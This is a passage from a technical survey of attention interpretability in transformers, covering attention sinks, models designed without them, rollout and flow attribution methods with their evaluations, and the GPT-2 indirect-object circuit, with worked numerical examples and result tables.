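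In GPT-2 the high score has a more specific source. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start from the fact that GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b^Q$ to every query. The score of position $i$ for position $j$, before scaling, therefore contains two parts that depend on $j$:

$$x_iW^Q\cdot x_jW^K \;+\; b^Q\cdot x_jW^K$$

The right-hand part doesn't involve $i$, so it raises or lowers a whole column of the heatmap. It is unusually large for the first position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text, and its first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in three entries. The key matrices and $b^Q$ respond strongly to those entries.

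To check that these parts cause the sink, the researchers changed them one at a time in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and ran it on 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention to position 1 in layers 4 to 11, counting only queries from the second half of each text, which have many other tokens to attend to.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
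|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the query constant to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Zero the 3 key-matrix columns for the extreme entries | 0.367 |
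| Zero 3 random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The sink depended almost entirely on the first word's position, and which word it was made no difference. The two swaps are the most informative tests, because only the signal that had passed through the feed-forward layer could move the sink. The query constant explains less, since the sink kept 45% of its strength without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other parts of the model must contribute.

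This circuit can't explain attention sinks in general, because many models have no query constant and Llama has no position vectors. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a small model with no position encoding. The repeated-token column in the first of their results above shows the difference in the models' attention. In GPT-2, the position vector still distinguishes position 1 when every token is the same. In Llama and Mistral, identical tokens all get identical vectors, including the massive activations, so the attention spreads over all of them. Fu and colleagues saw the same contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2.

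### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that training favours sinks because they protect a deep model from over-mixing. Each attention layer blends every position's vector with others, and after many layers the vectors can become so alike that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. A head that puts its attention on a token with a short value vector adds little to the incoming vector, which the residual connection carries forward almost unchanged. Sinks would then let the model turn heads off for most positions.

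They support this with an upper bound on how much a small change in one token can affect another. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route through the layers from one token to the other, then adds up the products. Weight that goes to the sink isn't available for routes between words. The number of routes grows with the depth of the model and the length of the text, so large models trained on long texts should need stronger sinks.

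In an experiment on Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' vectors much more widely when the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) was removed. But a model can come to rely on BOS in training. In the same researchers' small models, which were trained with BOS always first, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma result therefore isn't strong evidence of what sinks do in a normally working model, because Gemma may have stopped working properly without BOS.

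As predicted, the sink rate rises with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size in only one of the families they examined, Pythia, though with their lower threshold some models were already close to 100%. Barbero and colleagues' experiment on text length is more convincing. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and became more common with longer ones, while the prediction errors stayed similar.

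### Whether a sink carries information

The no-op account and the brake account agree that a sink adds little to a head's output. A head in Gemma's first layer illustrates both accounts. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise it attends to BOS. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to an apostrophe and almost none when it attends to BOS.

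A softmax head could hardly produce a short output vector without a sink, because its output is an average of value vectors, and an average of long vectors is short only if they cancel. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues for this kind of necessity mathematically, using tasks that depend on a trigger. Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about what sinks are for, but they read the variety of mechanisms that produce them as a sign that models need a sink and build one from whatever components are available.

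Other evidence suggests that sinks do affect a model's computation. Su and colleagues describe a study of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. Removing just 3 of its 6,144 networks destroyed the sinks and badly damaged the model's output. Sun and colleagues had earlier concluded that massive activations act as indispensable constants, nearly the same for every input. A sink with such a constant in its value vector would add the same thing to the model's calculations for every text.

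In a decoder, the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the first token and its position. If that token is always BOS, the vector is the same for every text. The vector may well be essential, but it contains no information about a particular review or question, so it can't be the reason one review gets a different verdict from another.

This argument doesn't cover every dark column. SEP in BERT can draw on the whole input, and only Clark and colleagues' measurements suggest that it doesn't. According to Su and colleagues, language models also have sinks at full stops and line breaks, and a full stop in the middle of a text can hold information about the sentence before it. Even a word with almost no meaning can carry information, as in Luger and colleagues' example of an "a" that had picked up information about Zambia. For such tokens, someone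 reading the heatmap would have to check the length of the value vector, or remove the token and see what changes.

### Models without the dark column

Engineers have practical reasons to get rid of sinks. One is that massive activations make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision, because a few extreme values stretch the range that must be covered. The simplest remedy is to give the model a dedicated place for spare attention. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learnable sink token at the start of every text. With that token and the latest 1,023 tokens stored, perplexity on a long text was 18.01, as good as the ordinary model's with four initial tokens. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was about the same. The drawback is that the model depends on the sink token. Without it, perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without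 its first tokens.

They also tried a fixed sink whose key and value are both zero, which amounts to adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. That model still used its first tokens as sinks to some extent, possibly because a zero key gives every query the same score of 0, so the head can't raise the score to stay idle. Gu and colleagues added a learnable key, which took over completely as the sink. The table compares their models by prediction error, where lower is better.

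| Attention | Parameters | Sink rate at first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key and zero value | 60 million | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 60 million | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 1 billion | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The sigmoid function maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. For these models, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights to calculate the sink rate. The result supports the view that the sum-to-1 rule at least partly causes sinks. At the larger size, the error was slightly higher, equivalent to about 3% more perplexity.

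Fu and colleagues keep the softmax but then subtract an amount from each weight and set negative results to zero. The amount starts at 1 divided by the number of available tokens, and each head can then learn its own. With three tokens, a nearly even row of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 becomes 0.03, 0 and 0, so the head does almost nothing. A model that combined this method with a change to how it encodes position averaged 48.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 47.3 for a standard transformer of the same size. Both models had only 340 million parameters, so the results don't show how the method works at the scale of commercial models.

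Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers the model calculates from the input, so the model can shrink the output without a sink. Su and colleagues report that gating improves performance and reduces the damage from low-precision storage, and that Qwen3-Next uses it. Gating requires extra parameters and calculations. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash instead have learned constants that absorb spare attention, which Fu and colleagues describe as virtual sink tokens. Some models still have the dark column. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which each query attends only to selected blocks of 128 tokens. They had to divide the work specially because nearly every query could select the same early block.

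A cleaner heatmap from one of these models isn't necessarily more complete. It doesn't show the gate, just as the maps from Xu and colleagues' captioning model didn't show the number that scaled the image's contribution. A heatmap with one column per token also leaves out a learned constant, because the constant belongs to no token. If most of a row's attention went to the constant, the row may look empty or, after rescaling, decisive.

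### What happens when a viewer hides the sink

Clark and colleagues left out the lines to SEP in one of their figures for clarity. exBERT has a switch that hides special tokens and rescales the remaining weights. Suppose the row for "film" in a decoder has weights of 0.90 on BOS, 0.06 on "dull" and 0.04 on "film" itself. Hiding BOS and rescaling raises the last two weights to 0.60 and 0.40.

The viewer has multiplied both weights by ten, and the factor differs from row to row and head to head. With 0.99 on the sink, it would be 100. Two heads that behave very differently can end up with the same picture:

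| Head | BOS | dull | film | Shown after hiding BOS and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Head A is nearly inactive at this position, while head B is active. A reader can't tell them apart from the rescaled heatmaps, and would probably think that head A strongly links "film" and "dull".

When a viewer averages heads, the result also depends on whether it hides BOS before or after averaging. Suppose head C gives 0.10 to BOS, 0.18 to "dull" and 0.72 to "film". If the viewer averages heads A and C, then hides BOS and rescales, "dull" gets 0.24 and "film" gets 0.76. If it hides BOS and rescales within each head before averaging, they get 0.40 and 0.60, because the idle head A now counts as much as the active head C.

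A viewer can avoid much of this by hiding the column without rescaling the other weights, or by printing the share of attention it hides beside each row. Shading by the length of the weighted vector often makes hiding unnecessary. Suppose BOS has a very short value vector and the two words have long ones. On a shared colour scale, the sink is then pale in both heads, and the words in head B are nine times as dark as those in head A.

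## Attention rollout and attention flow across layers

In a transformer's first layer, an attention weight on position 5 is a weight on the fifth token, because the vector there contains only that token and its position. The layer then adds information from other positions to that vector, so from the second layer on, the weight is on a mixture of tokens, although the heatmap still labels the column with the fifth token.

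Information from different positions can become extensively mixed over many layers even if each layer mixes little. Kobayashi and colleagues found that about four-fifths of each new vector in BERT-base comes from the position's own incoming vector. If every layer kept 80%, only $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%, of the vector entering the twelfth layer would have stayed at its position throughout. Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original word from later layers with high accuracy by training a linear map, but most of the vector's content may come from other positions.

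In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways to estimate how much attention a position pays to the original tokens. Both use only the attention weights, the same matrices that BertViz draws.

### Multiplying matrices or filling pipes

Both methods first average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$. They then account for the residual connection. If $V_l$ contains the vectors entering layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's output as

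$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again, which gives $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the layer of interest down to the first:

$$R_l = A_l A_{l-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R_l$ is the total weight of all routes through the layers from one output position to one input token. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it.

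Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes, with each entry of $A$ as a pipe's capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that can pass between an output position and an input token, given that whatever enters a junction must leave it. A single route can carry as much as its narrowest pipe. A route of 12 pipes with a capacity of 0.5 each therefore carries 0.5, whereas rollout gives it a weight of about 0.0002.

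Take the text "dull film" and a model with two layers:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

(A real softmax would give a small positive weight instead of 0.) Adding the residual connection gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

For the first output position, rollout gives "dull" 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45 and "film" 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55. Flow replaces each product with the smaller of the two numbers, so "dull" gets 0.6 + 0 = 0.60 and "film" gets 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. In deeper models, routes share connections, so adding up the routes doesn't work and flow needs an algorithm.

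| Attention from the first output position | dull | film |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Flow, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The last layer's weights are four to one in favour of "film", while the two estimates are nearly balanced. Most of this change comes from the residual connection. Multiplying $W_2$ by $W_1$ without it gives 0.1 and 0.9, which are more uneven than the last layer's weights.

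Abnar and Zuidema state that, with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, computation grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. The rollout figure fits one output position, because passing a single row through a layer's matrix takes $n^2$ multiplications. Multiplying the complete matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ per layer. For a 179-token film review in a 12-layer model, $dn^2$ is about 380,000 and $d^2n^4$ is about 150 billion. These numbers aren't running times, but they do reflect how the computation scales, and doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation for flow by 16.

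### Verbs and film sentences

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". It predicted the correct verb form 96% of the time.

They then replaced each token in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, a form of erasure they call blank-out. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences between the blank-out scores and the attention from CLS, the token whose output the model uses to predict the answer.

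| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw weights do well only in the first layer, where each position still represents one word, as one would expect if mixing is the problem. For this model, the plain first-layer heatmap was almost as good as the final rollout, but without the blank-out scores a user would have had no reason to choose that layer.

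The gap was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with input gradients. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for raw weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

They repeated the gradient comparison on 100 film-review sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and all three methods did poorly. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. Tracing attention back to the input therefore hardly helped in this pretrained sentiment model, although it had helped a great deal in a small model trained for one grammatical task.

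Abnar and Zuidema also tested the methods on BERT, using sentences with a masked pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of ___ love", only attention flow agreed with BERT's choice between "his" and "her". They present this as an illustration and warn that both rollout and flow make many simplifying assumptions.

### Half for the residual connection

The factor of 0.5 is based on the assumption that the residual connection and the attention heads contribute equally. If the residual connection instead contributes four-fifths, as Kobayashi and colleagues measured, $A$ becomes $0.2W + 0.8I$, and rollout in the "dull film" example gives 0.76 to "dull" and 0.24 to "film". The assumed share therefore determines which word scores higher.

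*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on versions of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks. It applied rollout to several kinds of single-layer map and compared the results with saliency scores (gradient × input). The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Single-layer map, combined by rollout | Film sentences | Does one sentence follow from another? | Hate speech |
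|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, half for the residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Raw weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted vectors, half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted vectors with the actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

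Using a measured share for the residual connection beat the raw weights on all three tasks, and using the lengths of the weighted vectors beat them by more. Surprisingly, the method in the fifth row adds a real part of BERT's calculation and ruins the result, so a more complete account of a layer is not always more accurate. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations in each BERT layer have extreme multipliers that work against each other. A map that includes only one of them exaggerates a few vector entries that the other would have shrunk.

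GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward layer's own contribution, and the comparison depends on treating gradient saliency as correct.

### Averaged heads

Averaging the heads gives idle heads the same weight as active ones. It also assumes that every head in a layer uses the outputs of all the heads below equally. If a layer 2 head responds only to the output of one layer 1 head, rollout still traces its input through the average of all the layer 1 heads.

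Abnar and Zuidema suggest studying a single head by multiplying its weights by the rollout of the averaged layers below it. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) also followed the head with the same number through every layer in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. They found the results easy to interpret and attribute this to heads tending to keep the same task from layer to layer. But they advise caution because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on, so a head can draw on every head below it.

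### Adding up contributions by distance

The length of a vector ignores its direction, as the example of cancelling vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) showed. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, dealt with this by measuring how close each token's part is to the whole. Let $y_i$ be the output of the attention block at position $i$, including the residual connection and layer normalisation, and let $T_{ij}$ be the part of it that came from token $j$. The contribution is proportional to

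$$\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Unlike the ordinary length, this sum doesn't square the entries, so a few very large ones dominate it less. In the example, the output is (0, 1), whose entries add up to 1. The two cancelling vectors are each at a distance of 3 and contribute nothing, while the third is at a distance of 0 and gets all the credit.

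Their method, ALTI, rescales these contributions so that each row sums to 1, then combines the layers by rollout. It needs no assumption about the residual share, because each position's own contribution already includes the residual vector.

Ferrando and colleagues evaluated it by removing up to half of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and measuring the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the results for BERT. Higher scores are better.

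| Method | Film sentences | Yelp reviews | IMDb reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Standard rollout came last in every column. ALTI also did best in the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens. Much of its advantage came from using distance instead of vector length. When the researchers switched only this back, the score for film sentences was 0.134, compared with 0.300 for the closest distance-based version.

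ALTI stops at the final vector and leaves out the classifier that turns it into a prediction. For a given review, its scores are the same for "positive" and "negative", so they can't show toward which label a word pushed the prediction. Rollout, flow and GlobEnc have the same limitation.

### Zeroing one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which takes the feed-forward layer into account. For each pair of positions, it sets one token's value vectors to zero in all heads of a layer, recalculates the other position's output and measures how far the output's direction changed. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Rollout then combines these measurements across layers.

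The evaluation used BERT on sentences where one word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. In "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", for example, "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". The table gives the rank correlation between the combined scores and blank-out.

| Method | BERT as pretrained | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weighted vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
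| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The 2020 experiment, where rollout reached 0.71, used a similar grammatical task and the same kind of test. Its model had half as many layers and learned only that task, so the result may not generalize to larger pretrained models. Even the best method here agrees only modestly with blank-out.

GlobEnc agreed closely with gradient saliency on other tasks but not with blank-out here, so the choice of comparison method matters. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites work showing that different gradient methods disagree considerably, and recommends testing on tasks where the relevant word is known in advance. In one of its examples, BERT had to choose between "was" and "were". Blanking out the subject, "pictures", lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.99. The gradient methods highlighted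 "hat", a distracting singular noun, and the attention-based methods mostly highlighted CLS.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues followed GlobEnc with DecompX in 2023. DecompX passes each token's part of the vectors from layer to layer, instead of reducing each part to its length before combining the layers. This matters in principle because lengths alone don't show which parts would cancel in a later layer.

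### Attention flow and Shapley values

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its players. A player's value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. For $n$ players and a payoff $v$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who precede $i$ in the order $R$.

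In the "dull film" example, let the two words be the players, and let the payoff for a set of words be the maximum total flow from those words to the first output position. The payoff is 0.60 for "dull" alone and 0.65 for "film" alone. Together they give only 1.00, because the pipes at the output position have capacities of 0.6 and 0.4. "Dull" adds 0.60 if it joins first and 0.35 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.475. The Shapley value of "film" is 0.525.

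Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claimed in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that a single maximum-flow calculation over a whole layer gives Shapley values. This would be useful because Shapley values have guaranteed properties, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, but usually take far too long to calculate exactly. In their proof, they state that blocking one token leaves the flow through other tokens in its layer unchanged.

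The example shows the mistake. With both words present, the largest total flow is 1.00, but "dull" can supply anything from 0.35 to 0.60 of it and "film" the rest, because the two compete for the same pipe of capacity 0.6. Either word can have the larger share, depending on which solution the algorithm returns. Metzger and colleagues (2022) pointed out this competition. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) added that such ties are common in practice, and that two equivalent ways of building the network can give different answers.

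Both groups proposed a fix. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that keeps the flow through every edge away from zero and from the edge's capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution. They also define the payoff as the sum of the tokens' flows.

With a payoff of this kind, each token adds its own score regardless of the order in which tokens join. Any list of scores therefore consists of Shapley values, including rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued could not be Shapley values of any game. Metzger and colleagues call their result trivial for this reason. Calling flow scores Shapley values doesn't make them more faithful, because the payoff is total attention flow and not the model's prediction.

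Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also tested their method by masking the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens in five classification tasks. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted label.

| Method | Film sentences | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
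| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow with weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than the raw weights on four of the five tasks. Flow beat the raw weights on four, but integrated gradients beat flow on all five. The best-performing version of flow uses the same calculation but includes gradients in the capacities, so its gain comes from the gradients.

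### Rollout in language models

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that rollout and flow would both favour early tokens in a decoder, because the mask lets more positions attend to them. If a decoder spreads its attention evenly over the permitted tokens in a three-token text, rollout from the last position gives the three tokens 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two layers. After 12 layers, it gives the first token 0.94, although no head gave that token more weight than any other permitted token. Metzger and colleagues correct for position in their flow method by dividing each token's flow by a number chosen so that all tokens score the same when all weights are equal.

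Attention sinks make the problem worse because each multiplication sends more weight to them. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the rollout in Qwen2 and Llama 3 models fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the beginning-of-sequence token, and that the maps for different texts looked much alike.

They trace this to the long routes. Multiplying out the matrices for $N$ layers gives

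$$\prod_{l=1}^{N}(W_l+I) = I+\sum_l W_l+\sum_{l<m}W_mW_l+\cdots$$

where each group of terms covers the routes that pass through attention a given number of times and otherwise follow the residual connection. In a 12-layer model there are 4,096 such routes, and only 299 of them, or 7%, use attention three times or fewer. Liang and colleagues suggest that models mix information in fewer steps than they have layers, so the long routes swamp the informative ones.

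They therefore kept the short routes separate. To test them, they trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced a map, then gave it maps from a language model it hadn't seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the text from 27.9% of rollout maps, 22.6% of ALTI maps and 76.5% of maps built from routes with three attention steps. Maps of the short routes thus differ between texts but look similar across models. This suited their aim of transferring trained components between models, but the test doesn't measure whether the maps identify the tokens that led to an output.

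Newer methods for generative models rely less on attention weights alone. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that reason over images and text, lists rollout and ALTI beside AttnLRP and information flow routes. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the attention operation, and information flow routes trace a prediction back through a graph of the model's internal states. The paper evaluates attribution methods by perturbing the tokens they rank and measuring how the prediction changes.

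Long answers add another kind of mixing, because a model's later words depend on the words it has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply a rollout-like calculation across generated tokens instead of layers. Their method, CAGE, starts with scores from any technique that measures the influence of earlier tokens on a new one. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales each new token's scores to sum to 1, and then passes the influence of intermediate tokens back to the prompt.

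Suppose the first generated token depends 0.9 on prompt word A and 0.1 on prompt word B. The second depends 0.1 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.7 on the first generated token. If we count only direct influence, B matters twice as much as A for the second token. If we also count influence through the first token, A gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with tasks that require several steps of retrieval or reasoning. They compared each scoring technique with and without the propagation step and reported average improvements of up to 40%. Discarding negative scores keeps the calculation stable, but CAGE then can't show when an earlier token made a later one less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the result as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

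## How later computation changes what an attention pattern means

Rollout and flow trace attention weights back to the input, but they can't show whether a token with a lot of attention made the model's answer more or less likely. That depends on what the rest of the model does with the attention head's output.

### From a head's output to a score

In a transformer, the residual connections turn the vector at each position into a running sum. The sum starts with the token's own vector $x_0$. Every head $h$ then adds its output $o_h$, and every feed-forward layer $l$ adds its output $m_l$. The model's score for a possible next token $w$ is the dot product of the finished sum at the last position with $w$'s learned vector $u_w$. Leaving aside a final layer normalisation, which rescales the sum, this is

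$$\text{score}(w)=\Big(x_0+\sum_h o_h+\sum_l m_l\Big)\cdot u_w$$

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The term $o_h\cdot u_w$ is the head's direct effect on the score for $w$.

Suppose two heads have identical heatmap rows at the last position, with a weight of 0.6 on the name "Mary", and copy almost nothing from other tokens. The vector that head A copies from "Mary" has a dot product of 5 with $u_{\text{Mary}}$, so A adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the score for "Mary". The vector that head B copies has a dot product of −5, so B subtracts 3. Adding 3 multiplies the odds of "Mary" by about 20, and subtracting 3 divides them by about 20.

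A head can also affect the prediction indirectly. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the running sum, so an earlier head can change which tokens they attend to and what they copy. Feed-forward layers also take this sum as input. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) measures how strongly a head drives a neuron in a later feed-forward layer by the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. For a given prompt, it counts a head as active if this product is more than two standard deviations above the average across heads. Such a head could have little direct effect on a token's score and still raise it by activating a neuron that promotes that token.

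To measure a head's total effect, researchers replace its output, rerun everything after it and see how the scores change. They can replace the output with zero, the head's average output, or the output the head produced for a different input, which is called activation patching. Zero is the simplest choice but an arbitrary one, since later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant.

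### Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

The measure of success was the score for the right name, "Mary", minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

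Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the heads that affect the answer directly. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated random names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Then they reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the copy, but only along routes to the final scores that pass through no other head. If the score difference fell, the head had been raising the score of "Mary" relative to the other name. These routes include feed-forward layers, so the measure is broader than $o_h\cdot u_w$.

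Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and they worked in opposite directions. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The copy score is the percentage of tested names that are among the five highest-scoring tokens when the head copies from them. For the negative heads, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output before computing the score.

| Type of head | Heads | Effect on the name it attends to | Copy score | Average head |
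|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Raises its score | Above 95 | Below 20 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lowers its score | 98 | 12 |

Both kinds of head attend from the last word to the earlier names, above all to "Mary". The Name Movers' average weight on "Mary" was 0.59. The heatmaps don't show that two of these five heads lower the score of the answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help by making GPT-2's predictions less confident, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

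The weights were still informative once the researchers knew what each head did. Across 500 examples, a Name Mover head's weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its output pointed towards that name. For these heads, a darker cell does mean a stronger push towards the name. But the researchers learned what the heads did by examining their output matrices and patching them, and a BertViz user would see only the attention weights.

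### Attending to John to choose Mary

Path patching can also identify which earlier heads determine where the Name Movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads, affect the Name Movers' queries. At the last position, these four heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the Name Movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

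The S-Inhibition Heads attend to "John", but this helps to produce "Mary" because the information they pass on makes later heads, the Name Movers, attend less to "John". A dark cell on "John" is therefore easy to misread as a sign that the head raises the score of "John". Measuring the heads' direct effect on the scores wouldn't reveal their role either, because their influence passes through the Name Movers.

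They pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues constructed inputs in which one signal pointed to the wrong name while the other stayed correct. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. GPT-2 can therefore use an attention head to pass on a position in the text, which a heatmap labelled with words doesn't show.

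Under this account, the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

The complete circuit has 26 heads of seven types and excludes the feed-forward layers, which Wang and colleagues left in place. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

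### Removing heads, and heads that compensate

The circuit in GPT-2 is consistent, for one task, with Michel and colleagues' finding that many of a model's heads can be removed with little effect on its performance. Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads only at the positions where the circuit uses them, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The score difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance.

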